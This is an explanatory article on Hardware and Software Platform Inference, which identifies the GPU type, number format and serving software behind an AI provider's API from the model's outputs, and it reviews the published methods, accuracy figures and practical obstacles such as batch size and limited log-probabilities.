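# Hardware and Software Platform Inference (HSPI): checking an AI provider's hardware claims from its model's outputs

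## What providers claim about their hardware, and why outputs can test it

Hardware and Software Platform Inference (HSPI) is the task of working out which type of chip and which software ran a machine-learning model, using only the model's inputs and outputs. Because of how computers do arithmetic, the same model, given the same input, returns slightly different numbers on different chips. Someone who has recorded those differences beforehand can try to recognise them in the outputs of a machine they cannot inspect.

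The reasons for checking a provider's hardware claims are mainly commercial. Many businesses that use a large language model rent it from a provider through an API, a connection over which their program sends text and receives a reply. The provider may advertise a named model, at a stated precision, on a named chip such as NVIDIA's H100, but the customer sees only the replies. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that customers cannot check these claims, while the provider can save money by moving the work to cheaper hardware. The paper also raises the less obvious concerns that the substitute chip may lack the protected mode that hides a customer's data from the machine's operator, or be in a different country from the one agreed.

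### Three claims in one advertisement

An advertisement like this makes claims about the model, the number format and the hardware, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

The claim about the model is that a particular trained network produces the answers. As Bruckner (2026) explains in *One Token Is Enough*, the client sends a request to a named model and gets text back, but nothing in the exchange proves that the name is right. Bruckner cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published model. Testing this claim is a separate field from testing hardware claims. Bruckner's method repeatedly asks a model for a random number between 1 and 100 and compares the spread of answers with that of a trusted copy.

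HSPI tests claims about both the number format and the hardware. Chips differ in the formats their circuits accept. The matrix units of NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, take only 16-bit FP16 numbers as input, while the H100's also take 8-bit numbers. Evidence about the format therefore narrows the list of likely chips, but it is not conclusive, because software can imitate a format that the chip lacks, as Zhang and colleagues did in some of their experiments.

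Customers can learn little about a provider's hardware from public documentation. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (June 2026), Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues searched the documents that accompany the roughly 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. For more than 40% of the models, they found no evidence of which chips were used in training. They found signs of NVIDIA hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models, but this may overstate how much developers disclose, because a mention of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, counted as strong evidence. These figures cover the hardware used to train models, whereas an API customer pays for the use of a model that is already trained, which is called serving. Ríos and colleagues call serving hardware "just as opaque" but did not count how often it is disclosed. They cite a test by the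 research group Epoch AI in which one model, GLM-4.6, scored anywhere from roughly 0% to 85% on the same science questions depending on which company served it. Rounding differences between chips are unlikely to reduce a working model's score to zero, so most of that range presumably comes from other differences in the providers' set-ups.

### From a prompt to a set of numbers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Some APIs return these as log-probabilities, and others return only the text. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the system picks a token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one.

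The number format determines how finely the computer can store each value during a computation. Moving to a coarser format, called quantization, saves memory and time but usually reduces accuracy a little. The table gives the precision and range of four floating-point formats, from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025). The gap above 1, which follows from the precision, is the distance from 1 to the next larger number the format can store.

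| Format | Bits of precision | Gap above 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 11 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 0.125 | 448 |

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 covers a far wider range of values, while FP16 is more precise within its narrower range. Integer formats such as INT8 store whole numbers together with a scale factor.

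The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU type is a product model, such as the A100 or the H100. Types are grouped into generations that share a basic design, or architecture. The V100 uses the Volta architecture, the A100 uses Ampere and the H100 uses Hopper. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) describes the serving stack, which runs on top of the chip, as a set of layers. These include attention code, which runs the step where the model relates each token to the others, and an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which groups incoming requests, manages memory and spreads the work over several chips.

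### Why the order of addition matters

A computer that keeps a limited number of digits has to round after each operation rather than once at the end, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary machine that rounds every result to the nearest whole number. If it adds 100.4, 0.4 and 0.5 from left to right, it first gets 100.8, which rounds to 101, and then 101.5, which rounds to 102. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.9, which rounds to 1, and then 101.4, which rounds to 101. Both results follow the machine's rounding rule, though 101 is closer to the exact answer of 101.3.

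Real chips round much more finely, but they can still return different results for the same calculation. Wimbauer and colleagues take two 100×100 matrices, one filled with 0.02 and the other with 0.005. Multiplying matching entries gives 10,000 products of 0.0001, which should add up to 1. In FP32, an A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. The A100's result is the closest FP32 number below 1, and the H100's is the sixteenth closest.

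A language model computes a huge number of such sums for each token, and the deviations pass from layer to layer. Users usually do not notice, because a small change in the logits seldom changes which token ranks highest, though it can when the top tokens are nearly tied. Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 0.38 on an A100 with the SGLang engine, and 0.50 on an H100 with the same engine but different attention code. Switching the engine to TensorRT-LLM, with the same GPU type and attention code, raised it to 0.56. A difference between two outputs therefore does not by itself show that the GPU type differs.

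### What the chip fixes and what software chooses

NVIDIA's GPUs do most matrix multiplication in dedicated circuits called tensor cores, and the order of addition inside a tensor core is fixed in the hardware. Khattak and Mikaitis worked out this arithmetic by feeding in test values, building a software model of the circuit and refining the model until it matched the chip bit for bit. For FP16 inputs, the A100's tensor core adds eight products and a running total with a single rounding at the end, while the V100's adds four products at a time. Before adding, the circuit lines the products up against the largest one, and bits that fall outside a fixed-width window can be lost. Tensor cores do not follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, because compliance would need more expensive circuitry, and manufacturers have not agreed on an alternative.

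Exponentials, reciprocals and square roots are another source of hardware differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that NVIDIA chips compute these with lookup tables specific to each architecture, and that the results can differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last binary place. NVIDIA warns that the same matrix routine, given the same inputs, may not produce identical bits on different architectures.

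Software controls everything above the single tensor-core instruction. One entry of a large matrix product may need thousands of multiplications, so the software cuts the work into tiles, feeds them through the tensor cores and combines the partial totals. It could add eight partial totals one after another, or add them in pairs and then add the pairs, and the two orders round differently. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that this order affects the final bits more than anything else. Often NVIDIA's closed library cuBLAS chooses the order, based on the dimensions of the matrices, so the bits can also change with batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The choice follows definite rules, which Yang and colleagues reconstructed from outside the library. They wrote routines that matched cuBLAS bit for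 bit on three chip types, except in one case that they attributed to a bug in the library.

### Equivalence classes

Some configurations produce exactly the same numbers. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme call a group of platforms with identical outputs an equivalence class in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023). They ran image classifiers on 75 platforms, 64 using CPUs and 11 using GPUs, and got up to 26 different outputs from the same model and input. A test of those outputs could not have distinguished two platforms in the same class, however many queries it used.

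HSPI cannot distinguish between platforms in the same equivalence class. Zhang and colleagues could not tell NVIDIA's RTX 8000 from its RTX 2080 Ti, which has very similar specifications, and they saw no effect from changing the CUDA version on one card. On A100s, however, Cankaya found that a model's internal values differed by 1–5% between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, though results were identical under 12.8 and 12.9. Cankaya traces the difference to changes in cuBLAS that led it to select other routines.

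Cankaya ran the same workload with the same software on A100 cards from two cloud companies, in two physical formats, and the outputs matched to the last bit. No two chips leave the factory with the same flaws, but manufacturers switch off faulty cores until each chip has the number in its product specification, which doesn't change the arithmetic of the remaining cores. NVIDIA promises in its cuBLAS documentation, quoted by a user in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, that a given version of the library will produce identical bits on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of core clusters. The signal therefore identifies a type of chip, but not which card did the work or where that card is.

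All of this assumes that a machine gives the same output when it repeats the same computation, and GPUs have not always done so. In the 2023 study, Schlögl and colleagues found that 39 of 99 GPU outputs varied from run to run. They used TensorFlow, which timed several methods for each layer just before the first run and kept the fastest, so other activity on the machine could change which method it chose. Engines for language models are more consistent. Cankaya got identical results on repeated runs of vLLM and of Hugging Face's Transformers library, except with some integer-quantized models whose code adds partial sums in whatever order they arrive.

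### From boundary samples to HSPI

The idea of identifying a machine from its outputs predates the current market for language models. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, borrowed it from media forensics, where investigators trace a photograph to a camera by the camera's characteristic noise. They ran three image classifiers on nine machines with different CPUs and grouped the machines by their exact outputs. Two Intel Skylake processors, one rented from Google and one from Amazon, gave identical results that differed from those of all the other machines. The paper's list of possible uses included letting customers check whether a cloud company supplies the platform they rented, which HSPI later took up.

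Comparing exact outputs is impossible when a service returns only a label such as "shirt" or "coat". The same three researchers therefore developed boundary samples, which are images altered too slightly for a viewer to notice but placed so close to the border between two labels that different processors label them differently. In one example from *iNNformant* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021), an AMD processor labelled an image "shirt" with 50.00011% confidence, while two older Intel processors labelled it "coat". The search for these images has two phases. A local phase moves the image towards the border on the tester's own machine, and a remote phase adjusts it further using the candidate machines, until one processor group labels it differently from all the others.

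These samples separated four groups of CPUs. The search started from 400 images in each of two standard collections and produced a usable sample for 70.5% of the clothing images in FMNIST but only 28.25% of the more varied photographs in CIFAR10. These percentages are success rates for the search, not for identifying the right processor with a finished sample. A failed search wastes only time, and Schlögl and colleagues estimated that about 85 attempts on CIFAR10 would almost certainly produce a sample for even the hardest group.

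*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) first appeared in November 2024 and was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. It defines the problem in general terms and extends it to language models and the GPUs that serve them. One of its procedures, HSPI-BI, still relies on boundary samples, renamed border inputs. A new procedure, HSPI-LD, trains a classifier on the bit patterns of returned logits. Both need a reference set, a list of candidate platforms from which the tester has already collected outputs. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic because anyone can rent the chips that providers use.

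They also stopped assuming that the tester always knows the model, and distinguished two settings. In the white-box setting, the tester knows which model the provider runs and can run a copy, as with openly released models such as Llama or Gemma, but still has no access to the provider's servers. In the black-box setting, the tester can reach the model only through the provider's interface, as with the proprietary models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tester then has no copy to run on the candidate chips, and so has to train the classifier on other models and hope that a chip leaves similar traces in the outputs of different models.

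## How to run the test when the model is known

In the white-box setting, the tester prepares the test by running the provider's model on rented chips. Both HSPI-LD and HSPI-BI work on image classifiers, but only HSPI-LD has worked well on language models.

### The HSPI-LD procedure

For language models, Zhang and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Choose the reference set. Each entry is a full configuration: a GPU type, a number format, the attention code and, on a server with several cards, a way of dividing the work among them. The classifier can answer only with a label from this set, so if the provider uses a chip that the tester left out, the answer will be the name of some other chip.

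2. Run the known model on every configuration, matching the provider's likely settings, including the batch size.

3. Send each configuration 256 prompts that ask for 16 random words. The tester also writes the start of the model's reply, a short introduction followed by three random words, and the model supplies the other 13. Many words would fit equally well at each point, so the highest logits lie close together.

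4. Keep the 256 highest logits for each generated token. Vocabularies differ in size from model to model, and a fixed number keeps the samples comparable.

5. Split each logit into its sign, exponent and fraction, and store each part as a separate integer. In FP32, the number −12.5 has a sign of 1, a stored exponent of 130 and a stored fraction of 4,718,592. The next FP32 number, about a millionth away, has the same sign and exponent but a fraction of 4,718,593. For small models, Zhang and colleagues used all 32 bits as separate inputs, which costs more.

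6. Join the numbers from four responses into one long list, which forms a single sample, and label it with its configuration. The 256 responses yield 64 samples if each response appears only once.

7. Train a support vector machine on the labelled samples.

8. Send the same kind of prompts to the provider, process the responses in the same way and classify them.

As described, the procedure needs an API that accepts a partly written reply and returns 256 log-probabilities for every token.

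A support vector machine (SVM) treats each sample as a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the list. In its simplest form, it finds the flat boundary that separates two groups of labelled points with the widest gap. The boundary has the equation w·x + b = 0, where x is a point in the space and training sets the weights w and the offset b. The SVM labels a new sample according to which side of the boundary it falls on.

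With more than two configurations, one option is to train a separate classifier for every pair. The *sklearn.multiclass.OneVsOneClassifier* tool in the Python library scikit-learn does this and chooses the class with the most votes. The result identifies a configuration but gives no degree of confidence. According to scikit-learn's user guide, SVMs do not directly provide probabilities, and estimating them requires an extra, computationally intensive round of cross-validation.

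### HSPI-BI and its loss function

HSPI-BI suits image classifiers because a pixel can change by a very small amount. To find a border image, the tester adjusts an ordinary picture until two configurations label it differently.

The search needs a loss function, a single number to push up or down. Zhang and colleagues build theirs from cross-entropy, which measures how poorly a network's output fits a given label. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to that label, so it is about 0.11 when p is 90% and 0.69 when p is 50%. Let A(x) and B(x) be the outputs of the two configurations for image x, and let a and b be the labels they currently choose. The first loss is

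L(x) = CE(A(x), b) + CE(B(x), a)

and the search tries to make it as large as possible. At the start, both configurations choose the same label, so raising the loss makes both less confident and moves the image towards a border. Once the labels differ, raising it further drives the two outputs apart.

Another version uses a target label t:

L(x) = CE(A(x), t) − CE(B(x), t)

Here the search minimizes the loss, which raises A's confidence in t and lowers B's. To single out one configuration among several, the tester sums the cross-entropy for t over all the others and subtracts the cross-entropy for t on the chosen one. Singling one out becomes harder as the reference set grows, and Zhang and colleagues then return to comparing configurations in pairs.

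After each step, the search pulls the image back to within a set distance of the original and rounds every pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255 so that the result is still a valid image file. This method, projected gradient descent, is also a standard way to make images that fool a classifier. Each step uses the outputs of all the configurations under comparison, so the machines must be connected during the search. Zhang and colleagues left some GPUs out of some experiments because connecting them was too difficult. Using a finished image is much easier because the tester only has to send it and read the label.

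Text does not allow such small adjustments, because there is nothing halfway between one token and another. HSPI-BI represents each token as a long row of zeros with a single 1, adjusts the values in the row, and picks the token with the highest value. A small adjustment may therefore have no effect, while a slightly larger one changes the token, and Zhang and colleagues found the search unstable. It did find a prompt that DistilGPT2, a small model, answered differently in FP16 and BF16. The search also ran short of GPU memory for larger models and bigger batches, because it has to store the model's intermediate values to work out how to change the input. HSPI-LD only runs the model forwards, and the tester can collect responses from one machine at a time.

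### Results on image classifiers

On a single GPU, HSPI-BI distinguished all seven number formats that Zhang and colleagues tried. It produced border images between an RTX 8000 and a newer data-centre GPU in five of the seven formats at a batch size of 1, but failed in the two 8-bit floating-point formats. The newer GPU is an A100 in the 2025 paper's table but an H100 in its text.

HSPI-LD also separated the seven formats in six image classifiers, and the A100 from the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti. Each sample held the logits for ten images of random noise, which produced more varied logits than ordinary photographs did. The accuracy was 100% throughout, but Zhang and colleagues state that this is training accuracy, measured on the same samples they used to train HSPI-LD's classifier. They argue that this is appropriate because the tester chooses the images and can send the same ones to the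 provider.

That argument holds if the provider's machine exactly repeats one of the reference computations. Otherwise, the 100% score on the training data is weak evidence, because an SVM with more inputs than training samples can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones, provided no two samples are identical. Here, ten images with ten possible labels give 100 logits, or 3,200 bits of input. The scores therefore show that the GPUs' outputs differed, but not that the classifier would recognise an A100 running slightly different software.

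### Results on language models

Zhang and colleagues tested HSPI-LD on language models in several experiments of increasing difficulty. Chance is the accuracy of random guessing.

| What the classifier had to tell apart | Classes | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and RTX A6000, both in FP16 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| FP16 and BF16 on an A100 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Plain attention and FlashAttention-2 on an A100 in FP16 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
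| FP16, BF16, an 8-bit format and a 4-bit format | 4 | 25% | 99.5–100% |
| 3 GPU types, 2 formats, 3 versions of the attention code | 18 | 5.6% | 83.9% |
| 2 GPU types, 2 formats, 2 versions of the attention code, 2 ways of dividing the work (SGLang) | 16 | 6.3% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B on 4 GPU types in 2 formats (SGLang) | 8 | 12.5% | 97.3% |
| Amazon Inferentia, AMD MI300X and NVIDIA H100 in 2 formats | 6 | 16.7% | 96.4% |

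The three two-way tests used Llama-3.1-8B and a fixed CUDA version. The test of four formats used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, with a separate classifier for each.

The 16-class test comes closest to commercial practice. Zhang and colleagues installed SGLang on rented servers with several L40 or A40 cards, left its usual optimisations on, and sent their queries through the same kind of API a customer would use. In one arrangement, four cards each ran a complete copy of the model. The other had two copies, each split across two cards. HSPI-LD could usually identify even this arrangement. However, the researchers had set up the servers themselves, so they knew the true configuration was in the reference set.

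In the experiment with Llama-3.1-70B, the model ran on two MI300X cards, four H100s, eight L40s or eight A40s, so the GPU type usually changed together with the number of cards. Splitting a matrix over a different number of cards changes the order of addition, and the classifier may have detected that difference rather than the chip. Only the L40 and the A40 used the same number of cards. They scored 96.9% and 92.2% in FP16, and both scored 100% in BF16. In the test across three vendors, the chip and its software always changed together, because each vendor has its own programming platform. This matters less to a customer, because a provider would use the same pairing.

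### Inside the 83.9%

The 83.9% is an average over 18 classes with very different scores. Each class pairs one of three GPU types with one of two number formats and one of three versions of the attention code: a plain version, PyTorch's built-in version (SDPA) or FlashAttention-2.

| GPU type | FP16, plain | FP16, SDPA | FP16, FlashAttention-2 | BF16, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 74.2% | 64.5% | 69.5% | 100% |
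| RTX A6000 | 68.0% | 65.6% | 68.8% | 100% |
| L40S | 68.8% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 100% |

All nine BF16 classes score 100%, while the nine FP16 classes average 67.8%. The headline figure is about halfway between the two because the experiment had equal numbers of each, so the more relevant figure for a given provider is the one for the format it uses. The classifier never labeled an FP16 sample as BF16, since that would have lowered the BF16 classes' perfect F1 scores. All the errors were therefore mix-ups among the nine FP16 classes, where random guessing would score 11%.

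The likely reason is that BF16 rounds more coarsely, in steps eight times as large as FP16's. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models in 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type (A100 or L40S), number of GPUs and batch size. The probability of the top-ranked token varied much more between set-ups in BF16 than in FP16, and hardly at all in FP32. For one reasoning model at temperature zero, more than 90% of answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yuan and colleagues were studying reproducibility and did not try to identify the chips, but larger deviations should make chips easier for a classifier to tell apart.

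The eight FP16 classes averaged 98.2% in the SGLang experiment, so FP16 does not always give poor results. That experiment used two GPU types instead of three and different attention code, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain which change improved the result. In the two-way tests, the classifier separated an A100 from an A6000 in FP16 without error. If it could separate every pair of the 18 classes that well, the right class would win all its votes and the overall score would also be 100%. Some of the other pairs must be harder, or the 18-class test may have used a different model, which its table does not name.

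These results don't give the accuracy for naming the GPU alone, because an answer in the 18-class test counts as correct only if the GPU type, the format and the attention code are all right. Labeling an A100 running FlashAttention-2 as an A100 running SDPA counts as an error, even though the GPU is right. The paper does not list which classes the classifier confused, so the accuracy for GPU type in FP16 could be anywhere from 67.8%, if every error named the wrong GPU, to 100%, if every error named the right one. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues give 83.9% to 100% as the accuracy for distinguishing GPUs, but the lower figure is the accuracy for naming the whole configuration.

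These scores apply to single samples of four responses, but a tester can collect many samples and take a majority vote. If 256 responses from a provider yield 64 samples, each with an independent 68% chance of receiving the right label, the right label would win a majority more than 99% of the time. Voting does not help if something shifts all the samples in the same direction, such as a library version missing from the reference set.

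### Training data and test data

Zhang and colleagues do not state how they split their language model data between training and testing. An SVM with thousands of inputs would normally score far above 68% on its own training data, so the FP16 results probably come from samples outside the training set.

The scores in the 18-class table correspond to whole numbers out of 256 (74.2%, for example, is 190 out of 256), which suggests that there were 256 test samples. But 256 responses in groups of four make only 64 separate samples. Zhang and colleagues may have collected more responses for testing, or they may have used the same response in several groups. If they did the latter before splitting the data into training and test sets, some test samples would share responses with training samples, which would inflate the scores. A tester can avoid this by setting aside some prompts for testing before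 forming any groups.

Wimbauer and colleagues are clearer about their labels and data. They train separate classifiers for the inference engine, the attention code and the GPU type, so they report a score for the GPU alone. Their method uses only the text of the replies. At temperature zero, it correctly identified which of three GPU types was used every time, across 30 configurations and three models. They describe this task as retrieval, because the classifier only has to match the replies to a pattern already in its training set. When they turned on random sampling, they kept the training and test data separate.

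The tester decides what to send, so reusing the same prompts is legitimate. But the resulting score measures how well the classifier recognizes configurations already in the reference set. To measure how well it handles small differences, the tester would have to train it on some software versions and test it on others.

### The cost of a test

Zhang and colleagues estimate that collecting the training samples takes about 60,000 tokens per class. At their upper price of $0.05 per 1,000 tokens, that costs $3 per class, or $48 for 16 classes. A tester who runs a known model on rented chips pays for machine time instead, and large models need many cards. The reference set for Llama-3.1-70B used 22 cards in total.

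Each option multiplies the number of classes. Two GPU types, two formats, two versions of the attention code and two ways of dividing the work make 16 classes. With one classifier per pair of classes, that takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 classifiers, and the 18-class experiment would take 153.

A tester who only wants to know the GPU type can merge the labels. Zhang and colleagues gave the eight L40 configurations one label and the eight A40 configurations another, then trained a two-way classifier on the same samples. It was right 98.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. This is the paper's most direct evidence on identifying a GPU type when the software varies, but it covers only two types, and the software options were the same in testing as in training.

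Merging reduced the number of classifiers from 120 to one but did not improve accuracy. The 16-way classifier identified the full configuration correctly 99.1% of the time, so it must have identified the GPU correctly at least that often. Merging also does not reduce the number of samples to collect, because the classifier still needs examples of each GPU type with every software option the provider might be using.

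## What goes wrong on a live service

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers ran the servers themselves. They knew the model and the software, and they could read as many logits as they wanted. A tester using a commercial API may have none of these advantages.

### The model is unknown

If the provider's model is proprietary, the tester is in the black-box setting and must train the classifier on other models. Zhang and colleagues first tried this with image-classification models. They trained the classifier on one model's outputs in seven number formats, then tested it on other models' outputs. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses members of a class or wrongly assigns other samples to it. Random guessing scores 0.144.

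HSPI-LD averaged between 0.486 and 0.677, depending on which model supplied the training data. It recognised BF16 and FP16 well in every case, but its score for FP32 ranged from 0 to 1. HSPI-BI did worse, with its border images averaging 0.345 at best. Those made on VGG16 scored 0.147, no better than guessing.

For language models, the classifier chose among four formats, so chance accuracy was 25%. Zhang and colleagues held out one or two of eight models for testing and trained the classifier on the rest.

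| Held-out model | FP16 | BF16 | 8-bit | 4-bit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0% | 0% | 86.5% | 4.1% | 22.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 100% | 7.4% | 29.3% | 78.3% | 53.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.9% | 96.9% | 98.0% | 9.3% | 60.3% |
| Both Qwen models | 85.3% | 27.4% | 45.0% | 79.7% | 59.4% |

The training set included at least one close relative of the Qwen models but none of Phi-3.5-mini. The result for Phi-3.5-mini was slightly below chance, which suggests that the method works mainly within a model family. The classifier also recognised FP16 but missed BF16 on the smaller Qwen model and did the reverse on the larger one, so a tester could not correct for a consistent bias.

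All these tests distinguished number formats, not GPU types. Each image experiment used only one type of GPU, and the language experiment compared only number formats. Zhang and colleagues therefore report no black-box accuracy for identifying GPUs, although their abstract mentions the black-box results right after the GPU accuracy.

"Hardware and Software Platform Inference" reports black-box results of up to three times chance in its abstract, but three to five times chance in its body. Only HSPI-LD on image classifiers fits the higher range, with F1 scores of 3.4 to 4.7 times chance. On language models, the best accuracy was 2.4 times chance.

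Sometimes the tester can get back to the white-box setting by identifying the model first. If it is an open model, the tester can download it and build a reference set. Bruckner found one flagship model, sold under a proprietary brand, whose answers were indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model.

Bruckner's check of a claimed identity has an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning it rejects that share of genuine models and accepts the same share of impostors. A shorter version with about 120 one-token queries has an equal error rate of 10.6%. Identifying a model without a claim to check is harder. Bruckner's method named the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance, and HSPI needs the exact model, not just the family. This remedy is not available if the weights have never left the company that trained them.

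### Two configurations give the same numbers

Some chips produce identical logits, so the test cannot tell them apart. A tester can find these matches in the reference set before contacting the provider. The clearest case is the RTX 8000 and RTX 2080 Ti. Zhang and colleagues note that both have compute capability 7.5, NVIDIA's version number for a chip's features, and about 550 tensor cores. The tester can only merge the two labels and report that the chip is one or the other. If a provider advertises the RTX 8000, a workstation card, the test cannot rule out the RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer card.

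It is hard to predict which configurations will give identical results. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, compared settings of the routines that language models run on GPUs. For one part of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 settings gave bit-identical results. In an attention routine, changing a single setting altered 31 of 32 log-probabilities. Nothing in the source code distinguished the two cases, so the researchers had to measure them.

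A tester could use the CUDA release notes to help decide which versions need their own entry, then confirm the choice with a few runs. For example, the update from 12.8 to 12.9 left Cankaya's A100 results unchanged, and its notes list no additions to the A100's matrix routines.

Some ways of dividing a model among cards also leave its outputs unchanged, so HSPI cannot detect how many cards are in use. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 on one, two and four A100s, with each card handling a different set of layers, and the outputs were identical. In this arrangement the cards only pass finished results to one another, so the order of addition stays the same.

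### Other customers' requests change the logits

On a busy server, the batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests, and changing it can alter everyone's logits. Zhang and colleagues found that they could distinguish hardware only if the reference data and the test used the same batch size. Some border images worked at several, but not all, batch sizes.

A tester sees this as different logits, and occasionally different text, for the same query at different times. When Xin and colleagues varied only the load on a standard SGLang server, its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

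Cankaya measured the effect by keeping one request fixed and adding others to the batch. The content of the other requests never mattered, only their number. The effect also depended on the stage of the computation:

- **Prefill**, in which the engine processes the whole prompt. The differences between batch sizes shrank as prompts got longer, and disappeared above about 4,000 tokens.
- **Decoding**, in which the engine produces the reply one token at a time. Some adjacent batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical results, but such matches became rarer as the text grew.

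Cankaya attributes this to the size of the matrices. In prefill, the number of rows is the batch size multiplied by the prompt length, and once the matrix is large enough, the library uses the same routine every time. In decoding, each request adds only one row, so adding a request can change which routine the library uses.

This problem can affect HSPI-LD because its prompts are short and nearly all its logits come from decoding. A tester could send prompts of more than 4,000 tokens and keep only the logits for the first token of each reply, which come from prefill. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Cankaya tried to identify chips this way, and it might not work on every live service. An engine may split a long prompt into chunks or process it alongside other customers' decoding. It may also reuse stored results from an earlier prompt with the same beginning, and Xin and colleagues found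 that this can change the bits. The tester could prevent most of this reuse by starting each prompt with a different sentence, as long as they ran the same prompts on the reference machines.

To account for differences in batch size, Zhang and colleagues propose collecting separate reference data for each common size. With four batch sizes, their 16-class experiment would have 64 classes, and the cost at their upper price would rise from $48 to $192. But engines such as vLLM add and remove requests continuously, so the batch size can change from one token to the next. It is probably more realistic to mix several batch sizes within each class, so that the classifier learns to ignore the variation.

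Cankaya's ranking of the sources of deviation gives some reason to expect this to work. Number format has the largest effect, followed by the attention code and then the GPU type. Batch size has a smaller effect than any of these.

Providers can also remove the effect by using batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a routine that runs on the GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a full set of these kernels. DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's cuBLAS library with its own, DeepGEMM. It also wrote two attention kernels that add in the same order, one for full loads and one for the remainder. The report describes the overhead in decoding as negligible.

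Xin and colleagues found that the batch-invariant modes built into SGLang and vLLM took 1.59 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

Batch-invariant kernels make HSPI simpler because the tester no longer has to match the batch size. Outputs still differ between chips because their tensor cores add and round differently. However, the reference set must include the kernels that the provider uses. A tester who assumes cuBLAS will have the wrong reference data for a service that runs DeepGEMM. Detent makes HSPI harder because it fixes certain settings in advance and tunes them to each provider's traffic, so the output bits depend on settings that an outsider does not know.

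### The API returns few log-probabilities or none

HSPI-LD used the 256 highest logits for each token, far more than the main commercial APIs return. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, as of October 2026, its API returns at most 20 and may return fewer. Support for the API's settings also varies by model, particularly among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

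Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* demonstrates log-probabilities with Gemini 2.5 Flash on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. The documentation of LangChain, a third-party programming library, gives a range of 1 to 20 for Google's models. In the forum post *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a developer reports that one of Google's newer interfaces lacks the setting. Anthropic's interface for requests in OpenAI's format ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

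These companies' main models are proprietary, so a tester could not build a white-box reference set for them anyway. The limits are more useful as a guide to what a company serving an open model might offer. Twenty values are less than 8% of the number HSPI-LD used, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how accuracy changes with fewer. A tester can measure this before querying the provider by keeping only the top 20 values in the reference data, retraining the classifier and checking its accuracy on held-out samples.

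### Identifying the chip from text alone

When the API returns only text, the tester can use the method that Wimbauer and colleagues published in May 2026. It requires the tester to know the model and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the provider places before each conversation. The method looks for questions on which tiny numerical differences change the visible answer. There are four kinds of prompt, each aimed at a different part of the computation:

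- **Rare strings.** The tester hides an unusual string of characters in unrelated text and asks the model to repeat it. The right token has close competitors, so small deviations during decoding can change the answer. The researchers wrote 1,700 of these prompts.
- **Yes-or-no questions.** The reply takes a single token, so any difference comes almost entirely from prefill. The 5,000 questions come from a public collection called BoolQ.
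- **Long texts.** The tester asks for a number buried in a text long enough for the engine to process in chunks. There are 150 of these.
- **Repetition.** The tester asks the model to repeat a word or sentence 100 times and counts the repetitions, which can reveal how the engine reuses stored results. There are 100 of these.

The method scores each reply between 0 and 1. For example, a yes-or-no question scores 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and a repetition prompt scores the fraction of the requested repetitions that the reply contains. The scores from all the prompts form a list, which a separate random forest classifies for each component. A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer.

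The 30 systems in the experiment ran each of ten workable pairings of engine and attention code on three GPU types (the H100, the A100 and the smaller L4). The three models were open and had 3 to 7 billion parameters.

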